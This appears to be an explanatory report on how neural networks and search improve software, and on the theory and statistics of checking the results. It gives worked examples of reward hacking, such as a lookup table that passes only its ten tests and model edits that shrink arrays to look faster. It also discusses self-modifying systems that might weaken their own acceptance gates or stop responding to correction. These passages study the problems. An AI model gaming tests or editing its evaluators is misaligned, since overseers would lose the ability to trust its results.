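# How neural networks improve software: methods, limits and the difficulty of checking the results

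## Programs, neural networks and automatic improvement

Automatic software improvement means using computer programs to change other programs so that they run faster, give better results or do things they could not do before. Computer scientists have worked on it since at least the 1980s, mostly by trying huge numbers of small changes and keeping the ones that helped. Neural networks now propose many of the changes, including whole new algorithms. Somebody still has to check whether the new program works well, and that part of the work has changed less.

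### Written and learned behaviour

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. Programmers write the instructions in a language such as C or Python, and in many languages a further program, the compiler, translates them into the machine instructions of a particular chip. Here is a small function (a named piece of program that takes an input and returns a result) which adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

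```
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        s = s + i
    return s
```

For n = 4, the program computes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 and returns 10. A reader who knows Python can work out what it does for any n without running it. If the answer is wrong, the fault is in one of its five lines.

A neural network also runs as a program, but its instructions are few and simple. It multiplies numbers, adds up the results, passes them on, and repeats. Its output depends almost entirely on the weights, the numbers used in the multiplications, and a large network has billions of them. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets their values. It feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and goes on to the next example.

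One could train a small network to do the job of `total` from pairs such as (4, 10) and (7, 28). Its answers would probably be close for values of n like those in its training. Its weights contain no line such as "add i to s", so an engineer would have to run it at n = 5,000 to learn how it behaves there. The engineer would also have to correct it indirectly, by changing the training examples, retraining it and testing it again.

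A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code, at first to predict the next piece of each text. Given a prompt, it produces more text or code, so a system with learned behaviour can produce ordinary written programs. Anyone who knows the programming language can read these programs, although nobody can read the model's weights the way one reads `total`.

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a system built on a language model that pursues software goals by acting in a development environment. The agent opens and edits files, runs commands, receives error messages and tries again, often over many steps. The ordinary code and prompts that let the model do this are called its scaffold, or in many papers its "harness". Some scaffolds give the model little freedom. Agentless, a system covered in the survey,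 follows a fixed sequence of locating a fault, repairing it and validating the repair, and its results are competitive with those of freer agents.

### What counts as an improvement

In the narrowest sense, improving a program means making it produce the same output with less time, memory or energy. The old program then serves as the standard of correctness, because the new one should return the same results. A looser aim is to produce better output. If a new version of a route planner finds shorter routes, its output is meant to differ from the old version's, and someone has to supply a measure of what a good route is. A program can also gain an ability, such as reading a file format it used to reject, and then there is no old behaviour to compare with. In practice these kinds of improvement overlap. A change may make a program much faster but slightly less accurate, and whether that is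 an improvement depends on who is using the program.

### A worked example

Suppose someone wants `total` to run faster and has ten tests, one for each n from 1 to 10. An automatic system proposes a changed version, called a candidate program. An evaluator, which is code that runs and scores the candidate, checks the ten answers and measures the running time. The system then keeps or discards the candidate and bases its next proposals on what it has kept. Evolutionary search repeats this cycle many times, using an archive, a stored set of earlier programs from which it picks the parents of new ones.

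One candidate replaces the loop with the formula n(n + 1)/2, which correctly returns 55 for n = 10. For n = 1,000,000, the loop needs a million additions, while the formula needs one addition, one multiplication and one division.

Another candidate is a lookup table holding the ten numbers 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36, 45 and 55. It passes every test and may be the fastest candidate on those tests, since it computes nothing. If so, the evaluator ranks it first. But it has no entry for n = 11, where the answer is 66, so it fails there.

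The table is a toy case of reward hacking, a high score reached in a way that does not do the intended job. A held-out test, one kept apart from the search so that no candidate could win by passing it, would catch this table at n = 11. It would not catch a table of the first thousand sums unless it went past a thousand. For the formula one can do better than testing. It is right for n = 1, because 1 × 2/2 = 1. And if it is right for some n, then adding the next number gives

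n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2,

which is the formula for n + 1. So it holds for every whole number from 1 up, and no quantity of tests could have established that.

Even so, the formula does not always give the same result as the loop. For n = −3, the loop has nothing to add and returns 0, while the formula returns 3. In C, with signed 32-bit integers, the loop gives correct sums up to n = 65,535. The formula goes wrong from n = 46,341, because the product n(n + 1) no longer fits, even though half of it would. Whether these differences matter depends on the specification, which states what the program must do. Ten tests are a poor substitute for a specification, against which people can test the program or prove it correct.

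Finding the formula does not require a neural network either. Matt Godbolt's essay *When compilers surprise you* (2025) shows Clang, a widely used C compiler, turning a loop of this kind into a closed formula. (His loop stops just below v, so the result is v(v − 1)/2.) This surprised Godbolt even after more than twenty years of working with compilers. GCC, another common compiler, kept the loop for the sum from 1 to n, according to a user's report in its bug tracker. The user asked for the formula because LLVM, the compiler framework beneath Clang, already produced it. A language model that proposed n(n + 1)/2 would therefore produce a large speed-up under that version of GCC and almost none under Clang, so any claimed speed-up has to be interpreted relative to the code and compiler it was compared with.

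### What a system can change

In the sum example, the system changes another program, but it can use the same cycle to change its own scaffold or weights. Both count as self-modification. Zhou and colleagues write the state of an agent after *t* rounds as a triple, A_t = (S_t, H_t, θ_t). S is stored assets such as memory, skills and tools, H is the architecture that organises the work, and θ is the weights. S and H together make up what this report calls the scaffold. Experience from coding leads to a proposed new triple, which the system keeps or discards as it did the function in the sum example. If the system keeps the new triple, it becomes A_{t+1}; otherwise, A_{t+1} = A_t.

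A change to the scaffold might be a new tool or a note about a past mistake. Changing the weights requires more training, often reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs, such as code that passed its tests, more likely. Zhou and colleagues observe that deeper changes can affect more later decisions, and that it is harder to attribute effects to them or to reverse them. An engineer can delete a bad note, but a bad lesson spread over billions of weights is harder to remove.

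They distinguish strictly between the two kinds of target. By their definition, making a target program faster is only task solving, and they put AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving algorithms with language models, in that category. The distinction affects what evidence is needed. A patch that passes its tests supports a claim about the patch, but to show that the *agent* has improved, someone has to compare the updated agent with a frozen copy of the old one, on held-out tasks and with equal resources. Otherwise the gain may come from extra attempts or from familiarity with the test cases.

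### Before language models

Alan Turing suggested a "genetical or evolutionary search" for intelligent programs in 1948. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, traces the idea through John Holland's genetic algorithms of 1975 to genetic programming. This method keeps a population of programs, runs each one on sample problems, and breeds the next generation from those that score well. New programs arise by mutation, which randomly changes one parent, and by crossover, which swaps parts between two parents. A person writes the scoring rule, called the "fitness function", which has the same role as the evaluator in the sum example.

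Genetic improvement applies this to existing software. Petke, Haraldsson and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic Improvement of Software*, surveyed the core papers from 1995 to 2015 and found that 96% of the empirical studies used evolutionary algorithms. William Langdon and Mark Harman, for example, evolved a population of patches to Bowtie2, a program of more than 50,000 lines that matches short stretches of DNA against a reference genome. In *Optimising Existing Software with Genetic Programming*, they reported that changing seven lines made the program run 70 times faster on average, and that the new version was at least as good functionally.

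The 70-fold speed-up holds for one kind of input, very short sequences from one laboratory's scanner, for which nobody had tuned the original Bowtie2. *Performance of genetic programming optimised Bowtie2 on genome comparison and analytic testing* (Langdon, 2015) reports tests of the evolved version on independent benchmarks with longer sequences. The average speed-up was 27%, and on the longest sequences the evolved version found about 2% fewer correct matches. This is still a worthwhile gain for roughly one day of processor time, but it came with some loss of accuracy, whereas on the original task the search had apparently improved both speed and accuracy.

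Such work makes edits blindly, by deleting a statement, copying one or swapping two. A language model can take over this step. *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023) reports a trial on jCodec, a Java video library. With random sampling, more of the model's patches passed the unit tests (small automatic checks of single parts of a program), though the standard edits gave more valid and more varied patches. In a search for speed, the best standard edit cut the running time by 508 milliseconds, and the best edit from the model cut it by 395. A method that proposes more working code is therefore not always the one that finds the best improvement. The trial covered only one project, three styles of prompt and a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

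Superoptimization tries every possible program in order of length instead of sampling blindly. Massalin (1987), in *Superoptimizer*, described a program that generates all sequences of machine instructions of length one, then of length two, and so on, until one of them computes the wanted function. The method is practical only if each candidate can be checked quickly. Massalin's first version compared programs by exact logic and got through about 40 candidates a second. Running each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs instead raised this to 50,000. For the function that returns the sign of a number (−1, 0 or 1), the inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every integer from −1024 to 1024. Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, points out that passing such a test does not guarantee a match. Massalin read through the programs that passed and had not yet found a wrong one. The search grows exponentially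 with program length, and a program of 12 instructions took several hours to find on the hardware of the time.

For the sign function a standard compiler produced nine instructions. Most programmers would need eight, Massalin judged, and clever ones six. The superoptimizer found four, with no comparisons and no jumps:

1. Double the input x. This pushes its sign bit into the carry flag, a one-bit store that the chip uses for overflow from arithmetic.
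2. Subtract a second register, and the carry, from that register. Whatever the register held before, it now holds −1 if x was negative and 0 if not.
3. Negate the doubled x. The point is only a side effect: the carry is now 1 unless x was 0.
4. Double the second register and add the carry. A negative x gives −2 + 1 = −1, zero gives 0, and a positive x gives 0 + 1 = 1.

### Three meanings of "beyond human programming"

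People who describe automatically produced code as beyond human programming may simply mean that no person wrote it. That is true of the four instructions, the Bowtie2 patch and the useless lookup table, so the description can apply to code of any quality. People may also be able to write such code themselves. In the two and a half years after the original release, Bowtie2's own developers added three of the seven evolved lines by hand, possibly without knowing of the evolved version.

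A stronger claim is that the code beats the best that people have written, which requires naming the human work it is compared with. Koza drew up eight criteria for calling a result "human-competitive", including that it improves on a patented invention, that it equals or betters the latest human solution to a long-standing problem, or that it "holds its own" in a competition. By these criteria he counted 76 results from genetic programming, but not all of them beat the best human work. One that did is a rule for cellular automata (grids of simple cells that update in step), which outdid every human-written rule known in 1996 for its task. Another result on the list, a team of simulated footballers, finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs in 1998. The sign function supports a stronger claim because the search was exhaustive. Massalin gives four instructions as the minimum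 for that instruction set, so no programmer can write a shorter version with it.

The remaining meaning is that nobody can follow the code, which depends on the readers as much as on the code and can change. Massalin called the logic of the four instructions "really convoluted" and then explained it in a paragraph. The formula n(n + 1)/2 would be easy to follow even if a machine had proposed it. The weights of a large language model are much harder to explain, but a model that nobody can follow may still write slower code than a competent programmer.

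## What theory proves and leaves open

An automatic improver can use proofs or tests to decide which changes to keep. Theorems limit what either method can guarantee. These theorems are easy to overinterpret, but they leave plenty of room for improving real programs.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility, typically the total reward expected over its remaining running time. The system is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

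The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and may do so badly. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, the utility function and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The searcher runs through small programs that write proofs, and these programs can also write proposed new code for the machine. It stops when it has a proof of this statement:

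expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of leaving the current code running.

The machine then runs the new code, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal because a proof that switching now is better also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. If the machine leaves its current code running, it continues to search and may find a better rewrite later, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes the value of every rewrite it might find by waiting.

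The theorem assumes that the utility function can be written down formally and that the axioms do not contradict each other. The axioms must also be true for the result to apply outside the machine, because a valid proof from a wrong description of the environment establishes nothing about the real one. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will find a proof, so a Gödel machine could run for a century without changing any of its code.

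The search is very slow. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their length. If there are K possible instructions, a program of length L gets about 1/K^L of the time, so a program that needs f steps to write the proof will finish after roughly f × K^L steps of searching. The factor K^L stays the same however hard the problem becomes, so the method counts as optimal under the usual convention of ignoring constant factors. With ten instructions and a program of length 20, the factor is 10^20. At a billion steps per second, each step of the right program would take about 3,000 years of searching. The machine may later replace the searcher with a faster one, but it has to use the original searcher to find the proof for that replacement.

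Some proofs that a change is useful would be easy. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of a subroutine, which is almost certainly worth the short time the change takes. Proving that new weights or a new scaffold will make a coding agent more useful would be harder, because the proof would need axioms about how users, test suites and other people's software behave. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) say the practical difficulty is obtaining the model and the proof for changes to complex learning systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent, uses benchmark tests instead of proofs. Even with unlimited computing time, some proofs would be impossible. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of those may be about useful rewrites.

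### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no general checker can determine, for every program, whether it does its job. His theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour (which outputs it gives for which inputs, as opposed to how its text looks) that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no checker can always stop and correctly report whether a given program has it.

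Correct sorting is a good case to prove, and the proof starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program M, run on a given input x, ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this in all cases. Suppose a program H could. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text. D then loops forever if P stops, and stops if P loops. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

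Now take any M and x and build this function:

```
def sort_list(items):
    run(M, x)
    return sorted(items)
```

For any program M and input x, we can write a function that runs M on x, ignores the result, and then sorts the list it was given. This function sorts every list correctly if M stops on x, but never returns anything if M runs forever. A general checker for correct sorting could therefore determine whether any M stops on any x. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

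Whether a candidate is better than the program it would replace is also a question about behaviour. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to self-improving systems, and call the automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a change a "gate". In their simplest example, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. The current program scores 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and runs that copy on its own code. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better. If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Any gate that always gives an answer is therefore wrong about the candidate built from it.

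Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a single gate, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They also prove that no method can, in general, return a single improvement from a list whenever the list contains one, although this task looks easier. Letting the gate make random choices does not help. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

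They also show that a proof-based gate such as Schmidhuber's, which accepts only real improvements, misses infinitely many of them across all possible pairs of old and new programs. Given endless time, a computer could list every improvement that has a proof, but not every real improvement, because that would require recognising old programs that run forever without giving an answer. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, someone could add them to the list by hand and complete it, which is impossible.

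### What a checker can still do

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that works for every program. It leaves open whether someone can settle the matter for a particular program, as the proof of n(n + 1)/2 did. Formal verification does this by proving that a program meets its specification. The theorem also allows a checker that may answer "don't know", which can be useful if it gives a definite answer often enough.

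Restricting the programming language also makes checking easier. Some sorting programs consist only of a fixed sequence of steps such as "compare items 3 and 7 and swap them if they are in the wrong order". If such a program sorts every list of 16 zeros and ones, it sorts every list of 16 items. There are only 65,536 lists of 16 zeros and ones, so checking them all takes a fraction of a second.

Limiting the inputs can have the same effect. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and if it contains no loops, as in Massalin's four instructions for the sign of a number, a modern computer can try them all. A function of two such numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years, which is impractical even though the problem is decidable.

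Limits on running time have a subtler drawback. If each candidate gets a fixed number of steps and there are finitely many candidates, a gate can run them all and pick out every one that scores better within the limit. The contrary candidate is no longer a threat, since it contains a copy of the gate and the gate takes longer to run than the limit allows. But the guarantee covers only the score within the limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

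| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved, but too late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow task fast and breaks another slow task. No version in the series exploits the gate or contains a copy of it, so this can happen in an ordinary search. Occasionally rerunning the versions with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. Version 5 is worse in practice only if someone would have waited for the slow answers.

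### What tests can guarantee

Tests cannot prove that a program works on all inputs, but random tests can put a limit on how often it fails. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use. The chance that it passes n tests, drawn at random from those inputs, is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

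The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 tests without a failure the bound is 1%, and a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 tests. A program with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. This does not mean that a program that passes has a 95% chance of having a failure rate within the bound, because that chance also depends on how likely good programs were to begin with.

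The calculation requires tests that resemble real use. The ten tests of the summing function didn't resemble it, and Langdon's evolved version of Bowtie2 lost most of its speed-up on DNA sequences longer than those it was evolved on. Even representative tests can miss failures on rare inputs. A program that fails once in 10,000 uses will pass 300 random tests about 97% of the time, and that one failure may matter a great deal to a bank or a hospital.

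The other condition is that nobody chose the program because it passed these tests. Automatic search breaks this condition because it selects programs that pass. If 1,000 candidates each fail on 1% of inputs, each has about a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 tests, so about 49 will pass. If they each fail on 2% of inputs, about two will pass, and the search will keep those two. The 1% bound is wrong for a program chosen this way. The remedy is to choose the program first and then draw 300 new tests.

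### The best of many candidates

Selection distorts scores as well as pass/fail results. Suppose a search produces 1,000 equally good candidates, and each measured score is the true score plus normally distributed noise (a bell curve). The highest measured score will be, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, even though that candidate is no better than the others.

Suppose every candidate takes 100 milliseconds to run, and the measured times vary with a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds. The fastest will then appear to take about 93.5 milliseconds, an apparent gain of 6.5% even though all the candidates are equally fast. The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 standard deviations for the best of ten to 4.9 for the best of a million.

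Averaging 100 measurements of each candidate would cut the noise to 0.2 milliseconds and the false gain to about 0.65 milliseconds. This reduces error from random variation in running time, but not from the choice of test cases, because repeating the same tests repeats that error. Testing only the winner on new cases takes less computation, and on average the new score equals the true value.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If quality and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, about half of the lead will remain when the winner is measured again. Searches over many rounds can go wrong repeatedly, because a candidate that won by luck becomes the parent of the next candidates.

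Wu and colleagues measured how often this happens in a small setting where they knew the right answers. Their programs computed the integrals of 36 functions by a standard method, with a choice of seven settings for how finely to divide the range. A setting's true score was the share of the 36 integrals that came out accurately enough. Over 40 rounds, the system proposed moving to another setting and compared it with the current one on eight randomly drawn tasks. When it adopted every change that looked better on those eight, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. When it tested promising changes again on fresh draws before adopting them, none of the 2,000 runs did. (By the rule above, this still allows a true rate of about 0.15%.)

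The extra tests improved the final score only from 75.8% to 77.7% and required nearly nine times as many comparisons. With a stricter standard of accuracy, the runs without extra tests made no mistakes and reached the same final score as the runs with them. Fresh tests guard against lucky results, but their benefit depends on how noisy the first tests are.

Wu and colleagues also want to guarantee that a whole run has at most a 5% chance of ever adopting a change that is no improvement. They divide this 5% among the confirmation tests, giving the k-th test a share of 5%/(k(k + 1)). The shares never total more than 5%, however long the run lasts, but the later tests become very strict. By the tenth, the permitted error is 0.045%, and in one simulated case this reduced the chance of accepting a small but real improvement from 29% to 4.6%. In the experiment with integrals, a constant 5% for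 each test did just as well and used fewer resources, but it gives no guarantee for a long run.

In the single-author preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) calculates how severe this trade-off can become. The gates in this analysis use a measured feature to sort changes into safe and unsafe ones. If the two groups overlap, a stricter threshold keeps out more unsafe changes but also more safe ones. With a million proposals and an allowance of one wrongly accepted change in total, even the best gate accepts only about 87 in a million safe changes, assuming normally distributed features one standard deviation apart. Scrivens puts this share at about half for a gate based on proofs. In a trial with GPT-2, an early language model, it was 35%, and the safety guarantee still depended on estimated constants. The size of the gap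 between testing and proving depends heavily on such assumptions.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search in 1997, are a common reason to doubt that any automatic improver can be good in general. They show that for any finite set of candidates and scores, all search strategies that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to candidates. For example, suppose that each of three programs, A, B and C, either works or does not, which makes eight possible situations. A search may test two of the programs. Testing A and B finds a working program in six of the eight situations, since both fail in the other two. Any other pair also succeeds in six, as does a strategy that chooses its second program based on the result of the first.

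Searches can make progress even when they all perform equally well. In the example, every search beats picking a single program without testing, which succeeds in four situations out of eight.

The average also gives equal weight to every possible assignment of scores, and hardly any of them resemble real software. For 1,000 programs that either work or fail, there are 2^1000 assignments. In nearly all of them, knowing that a program works doesn't help predict whether a copy with a renamed variable works, whereas in real software the copy works too. Small edits to real programs often leave most of their behaviour intact, and a trick that speeds up one loop often speeds up similar loops. Evolutionary search relies on the first regularity, and a language model trained on human code may have learned many others. The theorems do not apply to a collection of problems with such regularities, unless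 shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives another problem in the collection.

Theory rules out an improver that beats all others on every conceivable problem. A system that has become better at speeding up numerical code has adapted to regularities in that code, and only tests on other code can show whether the gain carries over. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, concludes that some systems have improved the way they produce later updates in limited settings, but that no study has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

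### When a self-modifying learner keeps its ability to generalise

A learner generalises if it does well on examples it has not seen. The usual guarantees of generalisation assume that the set of predictors the learner can choose from is fixed in advance, but a system that edits itself can enlarge that set. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) examine when the guarantees still hold.

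They measure the capacity of a set of predictors by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. In one of their examples, a learner sorts points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. With polynomials of degree d, it can label d + 1 different points in any way. If it raises the degree by one whenever that improves the fit, then by degree 19 it can perfectly fit any labels on 20 different points, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned anything.

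Their main theorem is that a self-modifying learner keeps its guarantee for every distribution of data exactly when the combined capacity of all the predictors it could ever reach is finite. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough, because many small sets of predictors can add up to a very large one.

They turn this into the "Two-Gate" rule for accepting changes. The new predictor must come from a set whose capacity limit was fixed before anyone looked at the validation data (the examples kept for comparing versions). It must also reduce the error on those data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest gap between measured and true error that the capacity limit allows with high probability, and τ is a chosen margin. The measured error may be too high by ε for the old version and too low by ε for the new one, so the true error still falls by at least τ. This also limits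 how many changes the rule can accept. If the true error starts at 30%, the best reachable error is 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the limit is ten.

Because every real computer has finite memory, the VC dimension of the programs it can run is also finite, but it may be enormous. Programs of up to 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, have a VC dimension of at most about 80,000. To ensure with 95% confidence that measured and true error differ by less than 5 percentage points for all of these programs at once, the simplest standard bound requires about 11 million test cases. About 740 are enough for a single program chosen before the tests are drawn, which is why it helps to draw fresh tests at the end of a search instead of reusing the ones that guided it.

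Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. Wang and colleagues note that modern neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case bounds of this kind predict. The theorem also assumes independent examples from an unchanging source, but an agent's own changes can affect what data it sees next. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the reasoning to human corrections, arguing that a finite number of them may no longer carry over to new situations if an agent's capacity grows without limit. This is also a worst-case argument, and it gives no estimate of how often current agents would stop responding to correction.

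The Two-Gate rule works only while the system cannot weaken it. If the system may edit the rule, another rule has to govern those edits, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress. The Statistical Gödel Machines of Xuening Wu and colleagues avoid it by preventing the system from changing the evaluator, the access to confirmation data or the record of the error budget. Such a system can change less of itself than Schmidhuber's, which could rewrite even its proof searcher if it had the required proof.

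## Experiments with networks trained to write faster code

A network can learn to improve programs by imitating changes that people made, or by making changes itself and receiving a reward when they help. Either way, researchers have to measure which version of a program is better many thousands of times. Running time is hard to measure, unlike program size, and this has shaped most of the experiments.

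### A learned rule inside a compiler

Compilers use rules of thumb for many decisions, such as when to inline a function call, which means replacing it with a copy of the function's body. Inlining saves the time taken by the call, but 20 copies of a long function can make a program much larger. LLVM's handwritten rule estimates the cost of each copy and compares it with a threshold that engineers have adjusted for years. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced this rule with a small neural network. The network takes 11 numbers about a call, such as how many of its arguments are constants, and outputs whether to inline it.

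The network cannot make the compiled program wrong, because LLVM's existing code still carries out the inlining. A bad decision only makes the program larger than necessary.

Trofin and colleagues trained the network to reduce size, which is quick to measure and comes out the same every time. Ideally, each decision to inline would earn this reward:

reward = size of caller before − size of caller after + size of the called function, if the compiler can now delete it.

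Suppose the calling function grows from 100 to 130 bytes and the called function takes up 40. If nothing else calls it, the compiler deletes it and the reward is 10. Otherwise the reward is −30.

The compiler cannot calculate this when it makes the decision, since it produces the machine code only later, after further decisions have changed the same functions. It can measure the total size at the end. The training procedure therefore gives every decision in a compilation the same credit. In its simplest form, the rule is

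change in weights ∝ (R − B) × sum over all decisions of ∇ log π.

Here R is the total size reduction, B is the reduction from LLVM's old rule on the same code, and π is the probability the network gave the decision it made. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to shift the weights to make that decision more likely. If the program comes out smaller than under the old rule, training makes all the network's decisions in that compilation more likely, including the bad ones. Bad decisions turn up more often in compilations that go badly, so these errors average out over many compilations, but that takes more data than rewarding each decision separately. To save time, Trofin and colleagues first trained the network to imitate the old rule.

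They trained it on more than 28,000 pieces of a Google search application. The compiled application was 4.95% smaller than with LLVM's setting for the smallest programs. Training took about 12 hours with 100 compilations running in parallel. They also tried evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to the weights, compiles with each altered network and moves the weights towards the alterations that did well. This method needs no record of individual decisions, but it used more than 20 times the computation and reduced the size by only 3.74%. With a deeper network and 150 hours of training, the reduction was 5.94%.

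The network adds about 1% to total compile time. A bigger drawback is that engineers cannot read the new rule, and Trofin and colleagues deliberately gave up readability. When the network handles a program badly, engineers can add the program to the training data and retrain, or go back to the old rule for that file. *Magellan* (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to the same inlining problem. AlphaEvolve writes the rule as ordinary code instead of a neural network, so engineers can read it again.

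### Learning from pairs of slow and fast programs

A language model can rewrite a whole program, so it has far more ways to improve the code, or break it, than an inlining rule does. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) trained models on C++ programs from programming contests, where people often submit a working solution and then a faster one. They collected 77,967 training pairs from 1,474 problems and required the later program in each pair to be more than 10% faster. Their opening example is again the summing loop replaced by a formula.

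This is supervised training. The model receives the slow program, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make the fast one more likely, by reducing

loss = −sum of log p(next piece of the fast program, given the slow program and the pieces so far).

Every piece of the human-written answer contributes to the weight update, so the training signal is much more direct than in MLGO. But the method depends on the second program in each pair really being faster. Shypula and colleagues used a standard benchmarking tool to time 500 pairs in which both programs were identical. On average, one program appeared 1.12 times as fast as the other, and in the top 5% of pairs the apparent speed-up was 1.91 times. A filter that requires a 10% speed-up would accept many pairs with no real difference if it used such timings. They therefore ran every program in gem5, a processor simulator that gives the same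 time on every run, which took over 42.8 million simulations.

The training pairs mix large improvements with small ones. In one variant, Shypula and colleagues scored each fast program from 1 to 10 for how close it came to the best solutions for its problem, then asked the trained model for programs that would score 10. With the same training pairs, this raised the average speed-up of CodeLlama 13B, an open model from Meta, from 2.71× to 5.65×. However, the share of programs for which the model produced at least one correct version fell from 75% to 71%.

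| Source of the faster program | Speed-up, one attempt | Speed-up, best of eight | Correct, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted to reason first | 1.25 | 1.60 | 92% |
| CodeLlama 13B, trained with marks | 2.95 | 5.65 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5, trained on selected and synthetic pairs | 3.02 | 6.86 | 95% |
| Individual human programmers | 3.66 | | 100% |

The paper's headline comparison is an average speedup of 6.86 for the model against 3.66 for people. The model's figure uses the best of its eight attempts, while the human figure uses one program by one person. With a single attempt, the model's figure is 3.02, lower than the human one. The fastest human program for each problem gives an average of 9.56, and the model reached 9.64 with 40 attempts per program.

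The same tests are used to decide which attempts are correct and to pick the fastest of them. When Shypula and colleagues examined 120 of the model's changes by hand, they found 10 whose speed-up came from reserving less memory for arrays. These programs may fail on inputs larger than those in the tests, as the lookup table of sums did at n = 11.

GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama are now several generations old, so these speed-ups are weak evidence of what current models can do. Most later work has trained models with rewards based directly on measured speed, so a person doesn't have to write the faster program first.

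### AlphaDev and the assembly game

AlphaDev, a system from DeepMind, is the best-known early case of a network rewarded for writing faster code. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) set up the writing of short routines as a single-player game. The routines are in assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions. Before each move, AlphaDev receives the program so far and the contents of memory and registers after the program has run on test inputs. It then adds one instruction. The reward rises with the number of correct outputs and falls as the program gets slower, measured by either the number of instructions or the running time.

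AlphaDev extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network assigns a probability to each possible next instruction and predicts the reward the unfinished program will eventually earn. A tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. Training then raises the probabilities of the instructions that the search explored most and moves the predictions closer to the rewards the programs earned. If programs that begin in a certain way usually earn high rewards, the predictions can show that an early instruction is useful long before the program is complete. Trofin and colleagues could not do this for inlining, because their 11 numbers contained too little information to predict the final size.

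Sorting three items shows what the game produced. Sorting libraries call such tiny routines repeatedly while they sort long lists. The best human version needed 18 instructions. It first compares the second and third items, B and C, and swaps them if necessary, so that B ≤ C. The remaining instructions compute

- smallest = min(A, B, C)
- middle = max(min(A, C), B)
- largest = max(A, C).

Since B ≤ C, the smallest of the three items is min(A, B). AlphaDev's program computes this instead of min(A, B, C), which saves one instruction. For A = 5, B = 2 and C = 7, it correctly returns 2, 5 and 7. Mankowitz and colleagues searched exhaustively through roughly 10^32 programs, which took more than three days even with shortcuts, and found that no program shorter than 17 instructions sorts three items. For five items, AlphaDev's program used 42 instructions, compared with 46 in the human one. For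 four items, both used 28.

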